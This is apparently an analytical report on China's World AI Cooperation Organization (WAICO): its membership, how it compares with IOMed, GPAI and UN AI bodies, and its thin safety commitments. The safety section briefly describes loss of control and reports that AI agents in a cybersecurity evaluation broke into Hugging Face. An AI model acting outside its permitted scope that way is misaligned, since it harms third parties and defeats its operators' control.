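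IOMed started quickly. Wolters Kluwer's *The IOMed Convention* reports that 33 countries signed the convention on 30 May 2025. It took effect on 29 August, after China, Nicaragua and Venezuela ratified it, according to IOMed's *The Convention on the Establishment of the International Organization for Mediation* (2025). The Governing Council first met on 20 October and authorized the organization to begin work, according to *The IOMed Convention*.

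WAICO has been slower than IOMed. IOMed had eight full members when its Governing Council met, a little over 140 days after its convention was signed. At the same point, in early December 2026, WAICO was known to have only China's ratification and Russia's decision to accept. China's ratification alone took 113 days, longer than IOMed's convention took to enter into force after signing.

After its quick start, IOMed grew steadily but modestly. Its secretary-general, Teresa Cheng, a former justice secretary of Hong Kong, said in Xinhua's *IOMed eyes inclusive global mediation ecosystem* (2026) that 48 states had signed or acceded by October 2026, and that 18 of them were full members. If WAICO's 38 founding members ratified at the same pace, about 14 would be full members by December 2027, and seven votes could be enough to pass a decision.

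WAICO may do even worse, because its members have less reason to hurry. Its signatories are already founding members, whereas the IOMed convention, in the text that Serbia's National Assembly considered, reserves that title for states that consent to be bound within five years of its entry into force.

A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand WAICO's membership vastly, mostly with more countries from the Global South. Chatham House also thinks strong Chinese AI models give WAICO an appeal to new members that it would otherwise lack. IOMed had no comparable product to attract members, so its record may understate how many states will sign up to WAICO. IOMed's record is a better guide to how many will ratify, since ratification depends on slow parliaments and busy ministries in many of the same countries.

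IOMed has also handled several cases, according to Teresa Cheng, including a maritime dispute between parties from China and Singapore that ended with a signed settlement after one day of mediation. This saved them from arbitration in more than one jurisdiction. Lin (2026), in *Hong Kong-based mediation body adds at least 1 more successful case*, had reported at least one further success in July. The organization has also held three rounds of training. These are small results for a body with 48 signatories, and the one dispute Cheng described does not seem to have been between governments, but IOMed had only just opened a year earlier.

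IOMed's task was easier than WAICO's in that a mediator needs only two parties with a dispute and a room to meet in. A Singaporean party could use IOMed without Singapore joining it. WAICO could offer an equally self-contained service, such as testing language models in Swahili or Lao for any government that asked. It could do so with a few dozen staff and without waiting for all its members to agree on how to govern AI.

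## Who has joined and who has stayed out

Most of the signatories so far are in Asia and Africa. Kendra Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes WAICO is gaining traction. SESEC names 37 signatories, and the table uses its regional groupings, which put Russia in Asia. The population figures are UN estimates for 2025.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 | People |
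|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 2.49 billion |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 550 million |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 260 million |
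| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 20 million |

Two of these names are easy to misread. Dominica is a Caribbean island of about 66,000 people, not the Dominican Republic. Congo is the Republic of the Congo, not the neighboring Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has about 17 times as many people and is not on the list.

China's own count had reached 38 by 3 November, when an official of the National Development and Reform Commission gave that figure at a press conference, according to ITHome's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026). Chinese officials do not appear to have named the 38th country or announced a 39th, so the calculations below use the 37 known names.

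### How much of the world the members cover

SESEC repeats an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's territory and population. By UN figures, they have about 3.32 billion of the world's 8.23 billion people, or 40 percent. Including the unnamed 38th member, the share is still below 45 percent unless that member is India.

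The claim about territory is also generous. Excluding Antarctica, the members have about 57 million of the world's 135 million square kilometers of land, or 42 percent. Russia alone has almost a third of the members' total.

China also accounts for much of the members' share of world population. The other 36 members have about 1.9 billion people, or 23 percent of humanity. All 37 produce about a quarter of world output, according to the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025 at market exchange rates. China produces roughly two-thirds of that, which leaves about 9 percent of world output for the other 36. Their share of AI computing power is probably lower still, because few of them have large data centers, but no reliable count seems to cover them all.

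The members' total population is most useful for judging China's claim to speak for the Global South. By that measure, India's absence matters most, because India alone would raise the members' share of the world's population to 58 percent.

### Who is missing

No EU state has signed, and neither have the United States, Japan, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria or Singapore. Many of the governments that have not signed had a convenient opportunity to do so, because WAIC opened the day after the signing ceremony. The Shanghai Municipal Government reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference.

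China plans to develop AI application centers with regional groups that differ greatly in how many of their members have joined the organization. The table uses each group's membership at the end of 2025 and excludes Saudi Arabia from BRICS because its status there was unclear.

| Group | Members that have joined WAICO | Some that have not |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | 9 of 10 | India |
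| BRICS | 7 of 10 | India, Egypt, United Arab Emirates |
| ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | 7 of 11 | Philippines, Thailand, Singapore |
| African Union | 13 of 55 | Nigeria, Egypt, Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| CELAC (Latin America and the Caribbean) | 5 of 33 | Mexico, Colombia, Argentina |
| Arab League | 3 of 22 | Egypt, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |

WAICO is strongest among China's neighbors and in the security bloc that China and Russia lead. In Latin America, three of the five members (Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela) have long been at odds with the United States. China can fairly call WAICO an organization of developing countries, but most developing countries have not joined.

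None of the large absentees appears to have explained publicly why it has not joined. The United States has come closest, since its officials reject global governance of AI altogether. The others' reasons have to be guessed from their actions.

India belongs to other bodies based in China, such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it is the second-largest shareholder. But it has a long-running border dispute with China and wants to lead the Global South on AI itself. In February 2026 it hosted an AI summit in New Delhi, where the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) also met. Signing in Shanghai five months later would have strengthened a rival for that leadership role.

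Saudi Arabia also leads the Digital Cooperation Organization, a group of mostly Middle Eastern, African and South Asian states. The group adopted an AI declaration with seven pillars, meant to let everyone enjoy AI's benefits without harm to anyone, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*. Its members include Oman and Pakistan, which later joined WAICO, so the Saudi government can work with some of WAICO's members on AI without joining an organization that China hosts.

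The United Arab Emirates has signed Pax Silica and depends on American chips for its largest data centers, so it has more to lose than most if Washington makes countries choose sides. Singapore is similarly exposed, and its national AI program already uses Alibaba's Qwen without WAICO. Nigeria's absence is harder to explain, because it has close relations with China and the offer of training and equipment seems well suited to it.

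Some countries may be missing from the list only because their paperwork is slow. Vietnam missed the ceremony on 16 July and signed 15 days later, though its maritime disputes with China could have seemed to explain its absence. Absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that a government has decided against joining, particularly for a country like Nigeria that has no obvious objection to the organization.

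### Three predictions made before the signing

In June 2026, Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries largely absent from Western-led AI bodies, that the organization would set no political condition for joining, and that few members would also belong to GPAI. They had no membership list to work from because, as Stan noted, no country had formally announced before July that it would join. But reports had already described which regions the invited countries came from, and the team says it turned these reports into predictions because they were not yet an official roster.

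The prediction was clearly right about developing countries outside the Western-led bodies. No WAICO member belongs to the OECD or the EU, and only three of the 37 members (Brunei, Oman and Russia) were high-income economies in the World Bank's 2025 classification.

The claim about Western-led bodies was mostly right, but at least seven of the 37 countries have taken part in one of the bodies Guey and colleagues examined. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are in GPAI. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British-hosted summit on AI safety in 2023. Kenya then became a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in 2024. Georgia was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which differs greatly from the World AI Cooperation Organization's treaty on what a government owes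 its citizens.

The countries that have joined have varied political systems, which is consistent with the rule that any state can join. Brazil, South Africa, Senegal and Dominica have changed governments through competitive elections. China, Cuba, Laos and Vietnam are one-party states, a sultan rules Brunei, and the army dominates Sudan's government. This mix was predictable, since Chinese officials had promised in 2025 that membership would be open to all states.

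In practice, membership may still depend on recognizing the People's Republic of China. About a dozen governments recognize Taiwan instead, and none of them is on the list. One is Eswatini, whose only neighbors, South Africa and Mozambique, have both signed. If recognition made no difference, one would expect about two of the dozen to have joined, so finding none could be chance. But it would be awkward for such a government to send its signature to China's foreign ministry when the two countries have no diplomatic relations.

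The World AI Cooperation Organization has few members in common with GPAI, whose membership has grown since its founding in 2020. According to the OECD, it and GPAI merged their work in 2024, bringing together all OECD members, the EU, Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. That made 44 countries plus the EU, and Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* gives the same total of 46 countries plus the EU.

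No WAICO member is in the OECD, so only GPAI's eight non-OECD members could belong to both groups. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia do, making up 3 of WAICO's 37 named members, or 8 percent. If the unnamed member also belonged to GPAI, the overlap would be 4 of 38, or 11 percent.

As predicted, this is lower than chance would produce. GPAI includes 46 of the UN's 193 member states, or 24 percent, so 37 states picked at random would include about nine GPAI members.

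The low overlap is harder to interpret. Guey and colleagues said in advance that it would reflect "self-selection by states on opposite sides of the field". But it is due entirely to the OECD's members, which are mostly rich. Three of the eight GPAI countries outside the OECD (38 percent) have joined WAICO, compared with 34 of the 147 UN members outside GPAI (23 percent). Among countries outside the OECD, belonging to GPAI does not seem to have discouraged governments from joining WAICO, though eight countries are too few to establish that it encouraged them.

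Part of the low overlap between WAICO and GPAI is probably due to GPAI's admission rules rather than self-selection. WAICO did not turn GPAI's members away, but GPAI screens its applicants and can refuse them. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI* explains that applicants must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, promote responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts. The existing members must then agree by consensus. Among WAICO's members, Belarus would be unlikely to be admitted, and Lesotho might struggle to find the experts.

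GPAI does not apply its political test very strictly, however. In a statement in New Delhi, GPAI (2026) said it wanted to expand "on the basis of shared values" and welcomed Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. The two organizations therefore differ more in how they describe their members than in whom they would accept.

### Whether the members form a bloc

DENIC, which runs Germany's .de internet domain, presents WAICO as a Chinese "counterweight" in *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026*. SESEC calls it a counterpart to GPAI for developing countries. A counterweight would need members that mostly share the same aims, and the membership list gives mixed evidence that they do.

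The case for a bloc is strongest for Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba. All four are under heavy American sanctions and have little prospect of legally getting advanced AI from American companies, so they give up no Western alternative by joining a Chinese organization.

Most other members have alternatives and are using them. Serbia chaired GPAI and hosted its summit in Belgrade in December 2024, less than two years before it signed in Shanghai. Serbia and Georgia are both candidates to join the EU and would have to apply its AI Act if admitted. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica.

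The same habit is visible outside AI. In January 2026 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn listed 26 founding members of the Board of Peace, an international organization set up by President Trump. Seven of them later joined WAICO: Belarus, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. That is 27 percent, compared with 19 percent of all UN members. These seven governments evidently thought they could belong to both an organization led by Trump and one proposed by China. Belarus joined the Board, so even a government that depends heavily on Russia may look for an opening to Washington.

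The countries now in WAICO have not always voted as a bloc on divisive subjects. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw its forces from Ukraine. Of the 37 countries now in WAICO, 13 voted in favor, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Serbia. Another of the 13 was Myanmar, whose ambassador was still loyal to the government that the army had overthrown. Russia and Belarus voted against, 17 countries including China abstained, and five did not vote. The vote was not about AI, on which members may agree more, but it suggests that China could not count on their support in a quarrel with the West.

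Even on AI, the signatories describe the organization differently. *Cameroon Joins the Founding States of WAICO*, from Cameroon's telecommunications regulator, ART, presents it as a body for coordinating international public policies on AI. South Africa's Solly Malatsi stressed that it involves no binding commitments. Governments with such different expectations can sign the same text in July and disagree at the first Council session.

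Most of the members are therefore better described as keeping several options open than as belonging to a bloc. This is to be expected, since signing requires so little of them. If Washington does demand exclusivity, as the State Department threatened in its draft letter, some members may never ratify.

Only states that have ratified can vote in the Council, so at first its voting members could look more like a bloc than the full list of signatories does. If Belarus and Iran follow China and Russia in ratifying while Brazil waits for its Congress, the governments with the fewest alternatives will write the rules of procedure.

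## Whether it competes with the United Nations and other AI bodies

Every state in WAICO also belongs to the UN, and some belong to other groups that work on AI. Chinese officials say WAICO will help the UN. Critics expect it to compete with the UN and with Western-led groups for the same governments' time, money and loyalty. Either could happen, because the founding agreement covers several subjects that older bodies already handle.

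### Who already works on AI governance

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every state. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI*, Oweke traces both bodies to the UN negotiations that produced the Global Digital Compact in 2024. Developing countries had their own negotiators in UN talks on AI, including Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 of them.

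The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. According to DENIC, the panel's chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They warned that by the time governments have good evidence about AI, it may be too late to act on it. The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), governments, companies, academics and civil society discussed the risks of a widening gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else.

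A second report is due in April 2027, and the Dialogue will meet again in New York in early May. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a step-by-step plan for these yearly meetings. But Magliveras points out that neither UN body can make binding law, and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty.

Two UN agencies also work on AI. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, adopted a voluntary recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 and helps governments check whether their laws and institutions are ready for AI. The United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. The ITU writes voluntary technical standards and hosts a yearly summit called AI for Good. In July 2026 it announced a commission on AI and the digital divide, chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff,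 the head of the software company Salesforce. DENIC finds it unclear how this commission relates to the UN's scientific panel. The UN system therefore has overlaps of its own, separate from any with WAICO.

The OECD, which hosts the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), published its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty's preamble includes support for extending cooperation to other states that share the same values (Council of Europe, 2024). To take effect, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from the organization's own members. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that nobody had ratified it. The EU had begun its ratification procedure by June 2025, the date of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*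 (2025).

Governments have also held a series of AI summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The summits have no treaty or permanent staff, so each host can largely choose the subject. Yao observes that the Paris and New Delhi summits shifted from safety toward development, innovation and investment, which brought them closer to WAICO's agenda.

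### Fifteen bodies and texts compared

Guey and colleagues compared WAICO with fourteen entries from across this field. Some are organizations, and others are texts such as a law or a summit declaration. The table gives the full results, with the score for formal structure under "Machinery".

| Body or text | Who may join | Orientation | Focus on development (0–2) | Machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
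| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Region | +1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and Panel | Any state | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide | Region | 0.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Seoul summit declaration | Club | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
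| Bletchley summit declaration | Club | −1.0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPAI | States that share its values | −1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| OECD principles | States with the required capabilities | −1.0 | 0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States that share its values | −1.0 | 0 | 3 |
| G7 code of conduct | States that share its values | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | States that share its values | −1.5 | 0 | 4 |
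| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0 | 5 |

The orientation score combines the marks for five principles, each 0, 0.5 or 1:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU AI Act scored −2.0, the lowest possible score, which means it got zero for sovereignty, development and openness, and the maximum for rights and safety.

(0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2.0

This score is a little low, because the Act exempts some open-source models from part of its rules. A coder who gave the Act half a point for openness would have scored it −1.5.

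WAICO's +2.0 can come about in several ways, and the paper's table gives only the totals. One possibility is full marks for everything except rights:

(1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1) = +2.0

That would fit the action plan adopted at the 2025 Shanghai conference, whose principles include sovereignty, development, open cooperation and "safety and controllability". So a high score doesn't mean a body ignores safety. The BRICS statement has the same score, but BRICS chooses its members.

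Guey and colleagues' main finding is that only two entries were both open to any state and clearly leaned toward sovereignty and development. These were WAICO and China's 2023 initiative, which was a declaration without an organization. The African Union shares much of WAICO's agenda but admits only African states. None of the eight Western-led entries got the top score for development, and six got zero. On this evidence, WAICO's supporters are right that the groups with the most money and expertise have not made poorer countries' access to AI their main concern.

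### How far the comparison can be trusted

Any state can join UNESCO, which has the top score for development and whose orientation is also positive. WAICO's position is therefore unique only if one draws a line between UNESCO's +1.0 and the +1.5 of China's initiative. Guey and colleagues place UNESCO near the center because it combines development with human rights.

The formula partly supports them. It adds three principles and subtracts only two, so scores can run from −2 to +3, and a text that strongly emphasized all five would get +1.0. UNESCO's score may simply mean that its recommendation covers all five. In that case, WAICO is distinctive because it puts development ahead of rights. An interest in development is not new, even combined with open membership.

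Small disagreements about scoring could change this result. Only one point separates WAICO from UNESCO, so two half-point changes would erase the difference. If a second coder gave WAICO half a point for rights, because it follows the UN Charter, and half a point less for openness, it would score +1.0. Researchers usually check for this by having two people score the same texts separately and measuring how often they agree. Guey and colleagues did not do this, but they list it as a next step. The four-point gap between WAICO and the EU AI Act is much safer, because closing it would take eight half-point changes.

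The team also chose its axes in advance, from theories about how institutions differ, and did not test whether other differences matter more. If the chart had separated treaties from voluntary texts, WAICO would have appeared next to the Council of Europe's convention and far from the BRICS statement. The fifteen cases were chosen from more than a hundred and leave out the ITU, which has nearly universal membership and a long record of work on the digital divide. Guey and colleagues answer that the ITU is a technical agency and does not govern AI in general. That is reasonable, but the distinction may not matter to a ministry that wants help with networks or standards.

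Finally, they scored WAICO from official statements made before there was a treaty, while several of the other bodies had negotiated legal texts. The signed agreement is slightly more restrictive than those statements. Under Article 10, any state may apply, but the Council approves applications. If the Council's ordinary voting rule applies, just over a third of the members voting could keep an applicant out. UNESCO's membership is more open, since every UN member has a right to join.

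The nine-page agreement raises the machinery score much more, from 1 to at least 3, by providing a charter, membership terms and voting rules. The last two points are for a secretariat and a budget, which Articles 5 and 9 provide for. WAICO scores 5 if provisions on paper are enough, which is as high as the EU AI Act and higher than GPAI. It scores only 3 if the secretariat must have staff and the budget must have an approved sum. The lower score is fairer because the team meant to measure what was in place.

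### The agreement's promise to work with the UN

Article 3 of the agreement, as Magliveras quotes it, lists among WAICO's functions promoting "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework" and cooperating with other international organizations. This is a stronger commitment than the general reference to the Charter, because it concerns the UN's current work on AI. But it leaves unclear whether WAICO should bring its members' policies into line with UN recommendations or try to bring the UN into line with what its members have agreed.

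The UN's two AI bodies also leave plenty of room for another organization, since neither is set up to train regulators in countries such as Lesotho or test models in languages such as Lao. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, starts from China's proposal and argues that AI needs its own treaty organization, as nuclear technology has in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The organization it proposes would check that members comply with safety standards, which goes well beyond anything China has announced for WAICO.

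WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global. That doesn't necessarily make it a rival to the UN, though critics could see it that way. The IAEA also has its own treaty, members and budget, but it works closely with the UN under a formal agreement and reports to the General Assembly every year. WAICO could make a similar arrangement once its Council meets.

### What Guterres said in Shanghai

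WAICO's supporters can quote António Guterres, who called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xinhua's report on WAICO's creation ended the second quotation there, so a reader would naturally assume that he meant a seat in WAICO.

DENIC quotes Guterres's next sentence: "And the table has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance." He was telling an audience in Shanghai that the place for every nation was the UN's own meeting, held in Geneva ten days earlier. The phrase "natural development" is also weaker than it looks, because it describes where WAICO came from and leaves open what it should do.

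Still, Guterres and the UN's technology envoy probably would not have gone to Shanghai if they had considered WAICO a threat to the Dialogue. According to Caixin Global, Guterres asked for affordable computing, more training and mutually recognized governance standards, and WAICO's stated functions cover much of that. He seems to have welcomed WAICO's help but reserved the main role for the UN. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will deal with WAICO once it starts work.

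### Time, money and loyalty

WAICO and UN meetings already compete for officials' time. Between 6 and 10 July 2026, Geneva hosted the Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on digital development. The WAICO signing followed in Shanghai on the 16th and the World AI Conference on the 17th. A UN meeting on cybersecurity opened in New York on the 20th. In a small government, one official may cover all these subjects and could have spent most of the month abroad. DENIC reports that participants in Geneva complained about the number of forums and that some called for a "dialogue of dialogues".

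In July 2025 the leaders of China and the other BRICS countries adopted a statement that, by Yao's account, rejected fragmented and duplicated AI governance and put the UN at the center. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO 20 days later. Supporters can say that nobody else was doing the practical work WAICO plans. That defense is weaker for its role in aligning members' "governance rules and technical standards", because the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization and the OECD already do some of this.

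Membership fees are unlikely to hurt the UN much. WAICO will follow the contribution scale of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. That scale has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries, according to Magliveras. Poor members should therefore owe little. China's spending matters far more. Money that China gives to programs in WAICO's name can't also go to the AI development fund that the UN plans to propose. But China might never have offered that money to the UN, where it would have less say over how to spend it.

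Critics argue that WAICO could change the UN from within without replacing it. Caster says in the CEIAS collection that China already prefers the more intergovernmental elements of the Global Digital Compact to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting where companies, engineers and campaigners take part alongside governments. According to DENIC, WAICO's treaty gives non-state groups no role, so its members would get used to settling AI questions without them. If members brought that habit to the Dialogue, the UN would keep its central position, but campaigners could lose their place in it.

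Magliveras thinks regulating AI should have been the UN's job, but he calls the UN "in tatters" and is not surprised that newcomers would try to "usurp" the role. He imagines WAICO adopting binding rules and then joining the Dialogue as an organization, with those rules as a starting point for everyone else. This is possible, but WAICO would first have to persuade its members to accept binding rules, and several of them joined on the understanding that it would require little of them.

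### Does "competitive regime creation" describe it?

Guey and colleagues describe the rivalry argument using the term "competitive regime creation", which they borrow from the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane. It means that governments unhappy with an existing institution build a new one to challenge its rules instead of staying and arguing for changes. A well-known example is the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which Germany and its allies founded in 2009, partly because they thought the older International Energy Agency favored fossil fuels and nuclear power.

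The description fits WAICO's relationship with the Western-led groups fairly well. China is outside the OECD and GPAI and would struggle to meet GPAI's test of shared values, and it has built an organization that has no such test. But the term implies a group of dissatisfied governments, and Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that one state has devised and so far carried out. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to GPAI and have not left it. Many other members seem to have joined for training and equipment rather than to overturn the OECD's principles.

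The World AI Cooperation Organization does not look much like a competitor to the UN. China has a permanent seat on the Security Council and got its 2024 AI resolution through the General Assembly, so it has little reason to bypass the UN. The UN also has no binding AI rules for a new body to challenge. The United States is more openly dissatisfied than China with the UN's work on AI, and it rejected the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

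Early in their paper, Guey and colleagues call competitive regime creation the best way to understand WAICO, but they later decide that a caucus of developing countries fits the evidence best. The two can be compatible, since a caucus can challenge existing rules by voting together. The relationship between a new body and existing ones can also change, as it did with IRENA. It and the International Energy Agency became partners in 2012, and they now publish a yearly report on energy access with the World Bank and two UN bodies.

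Any competition with GPAI is mainly for countries that have joined neither organization. Together, GPAI's members and WAICO's named members include 80 of the UN's 193 member states, leaving 113 uncommitted. WAICO grew quickly at first, but it had the same number of members in November as at the end of August, when DENIC counted 38.

### What conduct would settle the question

Friendly gestures toward the UN won't show whether WAICO is its partner or its rival, because a rival that wanted to look respectable would make them too. Either would invite the UN secretary-general, cite the Charter and perhaps apply for observer status at the General Assembly, which the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank has had since 2018. Decisions where helping the UN requires WAICO or China to give something up would be more useful evidence.

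Technical standards will probably be an early case of WAICO either working with other bodies or competing with them. Suppose its members agree on how to test a language model in Swahili. If they submit the test to the ITU or the International Organization for Standardization, those bodies may change it and will get much of the credit. If WAICO publishes its own version while one of them is working on the same problem, developers could face two tests, and the critics would have a strong example of competition.

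China will face a similar choice over money when the UN proposes its fund. A large Chinese contribution would support the view that WAICO supplements the UN's work. Giving the fund a token sum and then paying for a similar one in Shanghai would count against that view.

The Dialogue's meeting in May 2027 will show whether WAICO's members still send senior people to the UN's AI talks. The General Assembly is due to review the Global Digital Compact in the session that starts in September 2027. If WAICO's members use a common text to request more training and computing power, they will be doing what developing countries have long done at the UN. A joint proposal to exclude companies and campaigners from the Dialogue, or to move part of its work to Shanghai, would bear out Caster's warning.

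## What it does about the dangers of advanced AI

WAICO has taken no known action on AI safety, since its Council has apparently not met yet. The most capable AI systems pose dangers that no country can handle alone. Criminals could misuse a model to break into banks or power grids. A system could cause an accident, or act against its operators' wishes in ways they can't stop, which researchers call loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned before the US–China summit in May that a model developed in San Francisco or Shenzhen can be misused to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. A country that bans dangerous models could therefore still be attacked by someone using one abroad.

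### What the documents promise

The most detailed text on safety from WAICO's early history is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which WAIC adopted on the day Li Qiang proposed the organization. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives all thirteen points. Point 10 proposes a system for testing AI and assessing its risks, more sharing of information about threats, and arrangements for responding to emergencies. It also proposes work on traceability, which usually means keeping records so investigators can find out which AI service produced a harmful output and who was using it.

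The plan requires none of this. It would "explore" traceability and "promote" the sharing of threat information. Even the firmer proposal to "establish" a testing system sets no deadline and does not assign the work to any government or company. The plan does not mention WAICO. For technical standards, including those on safety, it relies on older bodies such as the ITU and the International Organization for Standardization. WAICO's Council could adopt all of point 10 as its program or ignore it.

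Point 12, on capacity-building, includes platforms for the mutual recognition of security assessments, which would suit WAICO well. Mutual recognition means that one country accepts the results of another's tests, so a country without a testing laboratory could rely on one in Brazil or China.

The founding agreement will bind its members once it is in force, but its known provisions on safety only state aims. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says WAICO should promote AI that is "safe", "beneficial" and "fair", and SESEC's summary adds the aim of mitigating unspecified risks. These aims do not oblige members to test models or report accidents, and no published summary mentions an article that does. The Council can set up working groups, but nobody appears to have announced one on safety.

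Xi was more specific in his speech at WAIC in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, writes in DigiChina's forum that the speech contains his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Kendra Schaefer notes that he also called for new laws, technical systems to monitor risks, and emergency response mechanisms. But his promise to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable does not commit WAICO to anything. It concerned China's own laws and standards, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

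The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues report that, according to people close to China's regulators, officials in practice use it to mean security and control of information. Arcesati says "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A WAICO test of whether a chatbot is safe could therefore check whether it helps people make a nerve agent or whether it discusses the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and members would have to read the test to know which they had agreed to.

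### What a safety body needs

An international organization normally can't give orders to a company. It relies on the company's home state, which can demand documents, impose fines and stop a release, so a safety body needs the developers' home states as members. WAICO's members include China, the home of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, but not the United States, the home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so most of the leading models are out of its reach. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, says Chinese models are approaching the frontier, so even rules for China alone would cover some very capable systems.

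Countries that host large data centers matter too. According to Graylin, Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they use through partners abroad. Malaysia, a WAICO member, is one of Southeast Asia's main data center locations. If some of this training takes place there, the Malaysian government could ask for information about it.

Testers also need access to models, preferably before release. A company can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove many of its safeguards with further training. Because Qwen and Kimi K3 have open weights, WAICO could test them today without permission, but it could only warn people about any danger it found. Earlier access would depend on Chinese companies or their government, and neither appears to have offered it. Schaefer expects the government to expand its own pre-release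 testing. If China shared those results with other members, WAICO would have much of what it needs to assess Chinese models.

Another requirement is a system for reporting incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, as the evaluator METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). WAICO could learn of the break-in only from public reports, and it still has no other way to learn of such incidents. A reporting system would need an agreed definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one. Graylin describes a proposal from a WAIC session for common incident categories, a standard report format and thresholds for deciding which cases are urgent.

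Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify others if radiation from an accident could reach them. WAICO's members could negotiate a similar agreement for AI, but they do not appear to have started.

Someone also has to check that developers and governments keep their promises. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies from several countries made voluntary safety commitments, including a promise to publish how they would handle severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments.

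AI models are harder to check than nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and seal, because anyone with access to a model can copy it. The largest training runs are easier to find because they use so many chips and so much electricity, but inspectors would still need to enter data centers or see company records. Given WAICO's emphasis on sovereignty, its members seem unlikely to agree to this soon.

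The Council could close some of these gaps by itself. As soon as it meets, it could set up a testing group or publish a form for reporting incidents. But it can't make the United States join, and a duty to admit inspectors would probably need an amendment or a separate treaty.

### Where the United States and China do talk

A global approach to AI safety depends on cooperation between the United States and China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The two countries have pursued it in bilateral talks, outside WAICO. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Direct talks on AI safety froze for two years after the Geneva meeting, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously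 optimistic*.

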